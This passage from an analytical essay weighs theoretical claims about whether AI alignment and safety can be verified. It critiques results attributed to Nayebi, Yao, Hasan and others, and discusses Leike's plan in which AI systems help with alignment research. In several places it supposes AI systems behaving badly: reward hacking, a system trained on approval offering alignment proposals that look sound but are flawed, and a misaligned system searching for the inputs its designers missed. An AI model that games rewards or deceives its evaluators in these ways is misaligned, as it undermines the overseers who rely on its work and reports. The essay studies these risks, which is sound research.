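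In another result, agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If those beliefs differ only about an event with probability around e^−D, where D is the number of states, the agents need about e^D samples to notice. For 100 states, that is about 2.7 × 10^43 samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large space of states. The theorem shows that sampling can miss rare failures, but agents who can state their beliefs directly need only 100 probabilities for 100 states, and the proofs about collision-avoidance networks cover whole regions without sampling.

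Nayebi also gives an example in which two agents with the same initial beliefs could need around 10^(10^13.28) operations to reach even rough agreement. That figure is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

These theorems are about agreement between agents, not about checking answers. Two agents can agree and both be wrong, and a fixed program can check an assignment against a formula without sharing any beliefs with whoever found it. Nayebi is fairly optimistic, concluding that alignment is possible in principle if people restrict the objectives and use the structure of particular tasks.

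### Claims that nobody can verify safety

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. The verification argument concerns policies, which are rules that turn each input into an action. Given a logical formula, we can build a policy that acts unsafely on exactly those assignments that make the formula false. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if every assignment makes the formula true, so verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. This argument closely resembles the earlier result about ReLU networks and is sound for perfect safety.

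The paper extends this to policies that may fail on a small share ε of inputs, provided ε is below the smallest possible non-zero error rate. If all m-bit inputs count equally, this rate is 2^−m. Yao argues that powerful systems will have to fail less than once in a billion times, and that this requirement falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But a tolerance of 10^−9 meets the theorem's condition only for inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can try all 537 million 29-bit inputs. For longer inputs, if a program can recognise an unsafe action, about three billion random tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.

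Random tests give little assurance if an adversary chooses the inputs. Yao defends worst-case analysis on this ground, since a capable system with the wrong goals would search for the cases its designers had missed. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But coNP-completeness is about the policies that are hardest to verify, and a developer can choose one that is easier. If an untrusted system proposes a policy that nobody can verify, the developer can reject it.

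The paper also claims that safe policies have measure zero, which means that a network with randomly chosen weights is safe with probability zero. This isn't true in general. If a single neuron outputs ReLU(wx) for inputs x from 0 to 1, and outputs above 1 count as unsafe, then every weight w between 0 and 1 is safe. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met a safety threshold of 0.01. Safe policies were rare in that simulation, but this doesn't support the claim that they have measure zero.

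*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues more carefully that no universal procedure can be at once infallible (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe one) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time). For programs with unlimited memory, the obstacle resembles the halting problem. Running a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but no method can confirm the absence of violations in every program that has none. For finite systems the question is decidable but PSPACE-hard, which makes it intractable only if P ≠ PSPACE, and nobody has proved that.

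A verifier can still be infallible and fast if it is incomplete, like the rule that accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls. Such programs can contain arbitrary text and so can be as complex as we like, but the rule correctly certifies that all of them halt. This limits the result in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, where Hasan (2026) argues that any fixed, sound verifier has a threshold of complexity beyond which it can't certify systems that comply with a policy. The result can't hold for every policy. Hasan recommends having each system supply a proof of its own compliance, which is how exact checkers already work.

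The pessimists' best reply is that restricting development to verifiable systems may exclude all the useful ones. People use large language models because they handle tasks that nobody has specified, and the transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters. This evidence is stronger than the general theorems, which would still be true if verification worked well on every system anyone wanted to build. This evidence does not rule out checking a large model's answers, because an exact checker does not have to analyse the model.

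### Whether alignment research is easier to judge than to do

Leike himself raised the main objection to his plan, which is that a system trained on people's approval has an incentive to produce alignment proposals that look good but have a fundamental flaw. He considered it a core difficulty to know whether a proposal is on level two, where people could confirm every real flaw once an assistant pointed it out.

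He replied that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble anyway, because nobody could convince a colleague of a good idea and everyone would have to think of it independently. This is a reasonable argument that evaluation is often easier than production among people who want to be understood. It is weaker for proposals that training has selected for approval, which is the case Wentworth meant when he warned of an adversary.

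The error in the 2025 preprint on prover-estimator debate fits Leike's view that people can confirm a flaw once somebody points it out. Other researchers found the error, and the original team was then able to confirm it and repair the definition. The case also shows that capable, honest experts can miss a flaw even when they have good reason to look for it.

His strongest point was that checking a method may be enough even if people can't check everything it is used for. Mathematicians prove theorems about problems that no program can solve, and readers can check the proofs. Similarly, people might verify an alignment technique that then works on tasks far beyond their own judgement. Lean can check a proof of this kind for a debate protocol's soundness theorem. But the theorem will assume that human judges are right about the final step, and only experiments with people can show how often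 they are.
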